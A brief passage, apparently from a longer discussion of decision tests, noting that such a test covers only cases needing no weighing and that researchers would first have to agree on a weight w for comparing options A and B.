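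Such a test would cover only cases that need no weighing, since an officer with enough time could find the answer by comparing the columns one by one. For a pair like A and B, the researchers would first have to agree on *w*.
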